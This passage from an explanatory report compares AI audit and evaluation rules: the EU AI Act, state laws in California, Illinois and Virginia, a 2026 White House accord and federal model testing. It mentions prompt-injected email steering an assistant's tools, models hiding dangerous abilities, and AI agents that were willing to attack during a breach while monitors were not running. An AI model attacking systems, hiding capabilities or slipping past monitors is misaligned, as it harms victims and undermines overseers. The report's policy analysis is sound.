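| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of AI systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Closest to a security audit, since it covers the whole system | Usually the provider itself | What level of security is "appropriate" |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Model evaluation, plus security for the model and its infrastructure | The provider; a voluntary code adds outside evaluators | Which tests reflect the state of the art |
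| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published risk assessments and security practices; no compulsory outside audit | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | How much outside checking is enough |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | A yearly audit, in a law that covers both catastrophic risk and cybersecurity | An independent third party | How deeply the auditor must test models and systems |
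| White House accord | Six companies | An assessment of controls, which could include both | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Qualifications, scope and a completion date |

### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems. These include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and certain other listed uses, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An assistant that summarises mail and drafts replies would not normally be high-risk, but a version sold to filter job applications probably would be.

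A high-risk system must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose throughout its life. It must also resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists poisoned training data, inputs designed to mislead the model and attacks on confidentiality. An email that makes an assistant misuse its tools fits the description, though the article doesn't use the term "prompt injection".

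For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies, and the Act requires no external audit. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned for the change in the original one. This rule is similar to the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose, except that the provider usually decides whether a change is substantial.

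The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", rather than applications. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

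That last duty mainly concerns the developer's own security. An auditor checking it would examine whether someone could steal the model's weights, but not the mail assistant's permissions. The mail company doesn't take on these duties by renting a model, although it benefits if the developer fulfils them.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Europe therefore has a public body that can order an examination the developer doesn't want, which the American arrangements mostly lack.

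A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how providers can comply with these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter expects signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators as well as their own. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, and when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while such evaluators are scarce. The code also mentions outside security reviews, so a signatory might commission both a model evaluation and a security audit.

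An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, requires companies that handle personal data to regularly test and assess their security measures. This duty covers the mail company's handling of its European customers' data, whatever model it rents. The regulation doesn't require an outsider to carry out the tests, but a recent external audit would be useful evidence after a breach.

### State laws

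California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must explain how the company assesses risks, including how it uses outsiders, and how it protects unreleased model weights. When the company releases a new model, it must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it could comply by disclosing that none were.

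The law also limits catastrophic risk to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of one customer's tax documents is far below that threshold, so a developer's published framework will probably contain little about such attacks.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check. The report calls the law a critical first step and argues that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", because without enough competent outside evaluators the state would have to rely heavily on the companies' own accounts.

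Three states passed laws about outside auditors in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the bills in Illinois and California.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access, record keeping and publication of results. Developers must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. A thorough auditor would therefore need evidence from both model evaluations and security testing. But an auditor could do much less and check only whether the developer followed its own framework, without assessing the framework itself.

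California passed two laws about auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency is to bring together working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Its effect depends on what counts as an "AI audit". The penetration testers that the mail company hires may have to register if the term covers tests of ordinary AI products, but most of them won't if it covers only audits that other laws require.

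Virginia's more cautious HB 797 directs a state commission to study the licensing of outside auditors and recommend legislation, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027. Illinois has made audits compulsory while two other states are still deciding who should be allowed to perform them. The coalition describes NIST's voluntary 2023 framework as the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. Two Illinois developers could choose auditors with very different methods, and their results would be hard to compare.

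### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of checks that each company promises to introduce:

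1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use. They cover capabilities, alignment, and cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

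A company could arguably fulfil this plan's promise of an external check by hiring accountants to check whether staff respond to alerts, a security firm to try to get past the monitoring, or a research group to test whether the model hides dangerous abilities. These checks would produce very different evidence, and the plan's requirement isn't quite for a model evaluation or a security audit. Desai argues that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine an organisation's controls.

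In the case of the summer's breach of Hugging Face, for example, an accountant could have confirmed that OpenAI had monitoring software and a procedure for alerts, but finding out that the monitors weren't running on the relevant evaluations would have required more technical knowledge. A model evaluation could have shown that the agents were willing to attack, but not that staff would let the runs continue after a warning.

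The accord set no dates at first. On 3 December, after meeting with the government's AI task force, the companies agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold the first meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

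The companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, so an auditor may have to agree on a scope and a price without knowing what it will check. Each company will also write the standards itself, and lenient standards would be easier to pass. The auditor could reduce this problem by judging the standards as well as compliance with them, but the accord doesn't clearly require that.

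The accord doesn't define independence. Like Desai, another auditor wants it to set rules, and argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Buyers would gain too, since they can rarely tell a careful audit from a cheap one before something goes wrong.

Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the accord's promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also still opposes federal legislation. The accord's text, however, acknowledges that turning the steps into law may make sense over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If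 Congress does legislate, the first round of voluntary audits will probably influence what it considers normal, which is another reason to watch how narrowly the companies define those audits.

### Testing by the federal government

The US government also tests models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes voluntary agreements with developers that allow CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate models before and after release. These are model evaluations, so they don't cover products such as the mail assistant.

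In August, the government and the leading developers agreed on another voluntary framework, which the government has kept private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies have objected to the secrecy. A customer who hears that a model went through federal testing therefore can't look up what the framework required or what would have counted as a failure.

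Government testers can also come under political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The report doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But the White House negotiated the accord with the same developers and has an interest in its success, so a favourable federal evaluation would be more credible if the centre published its methods and results.
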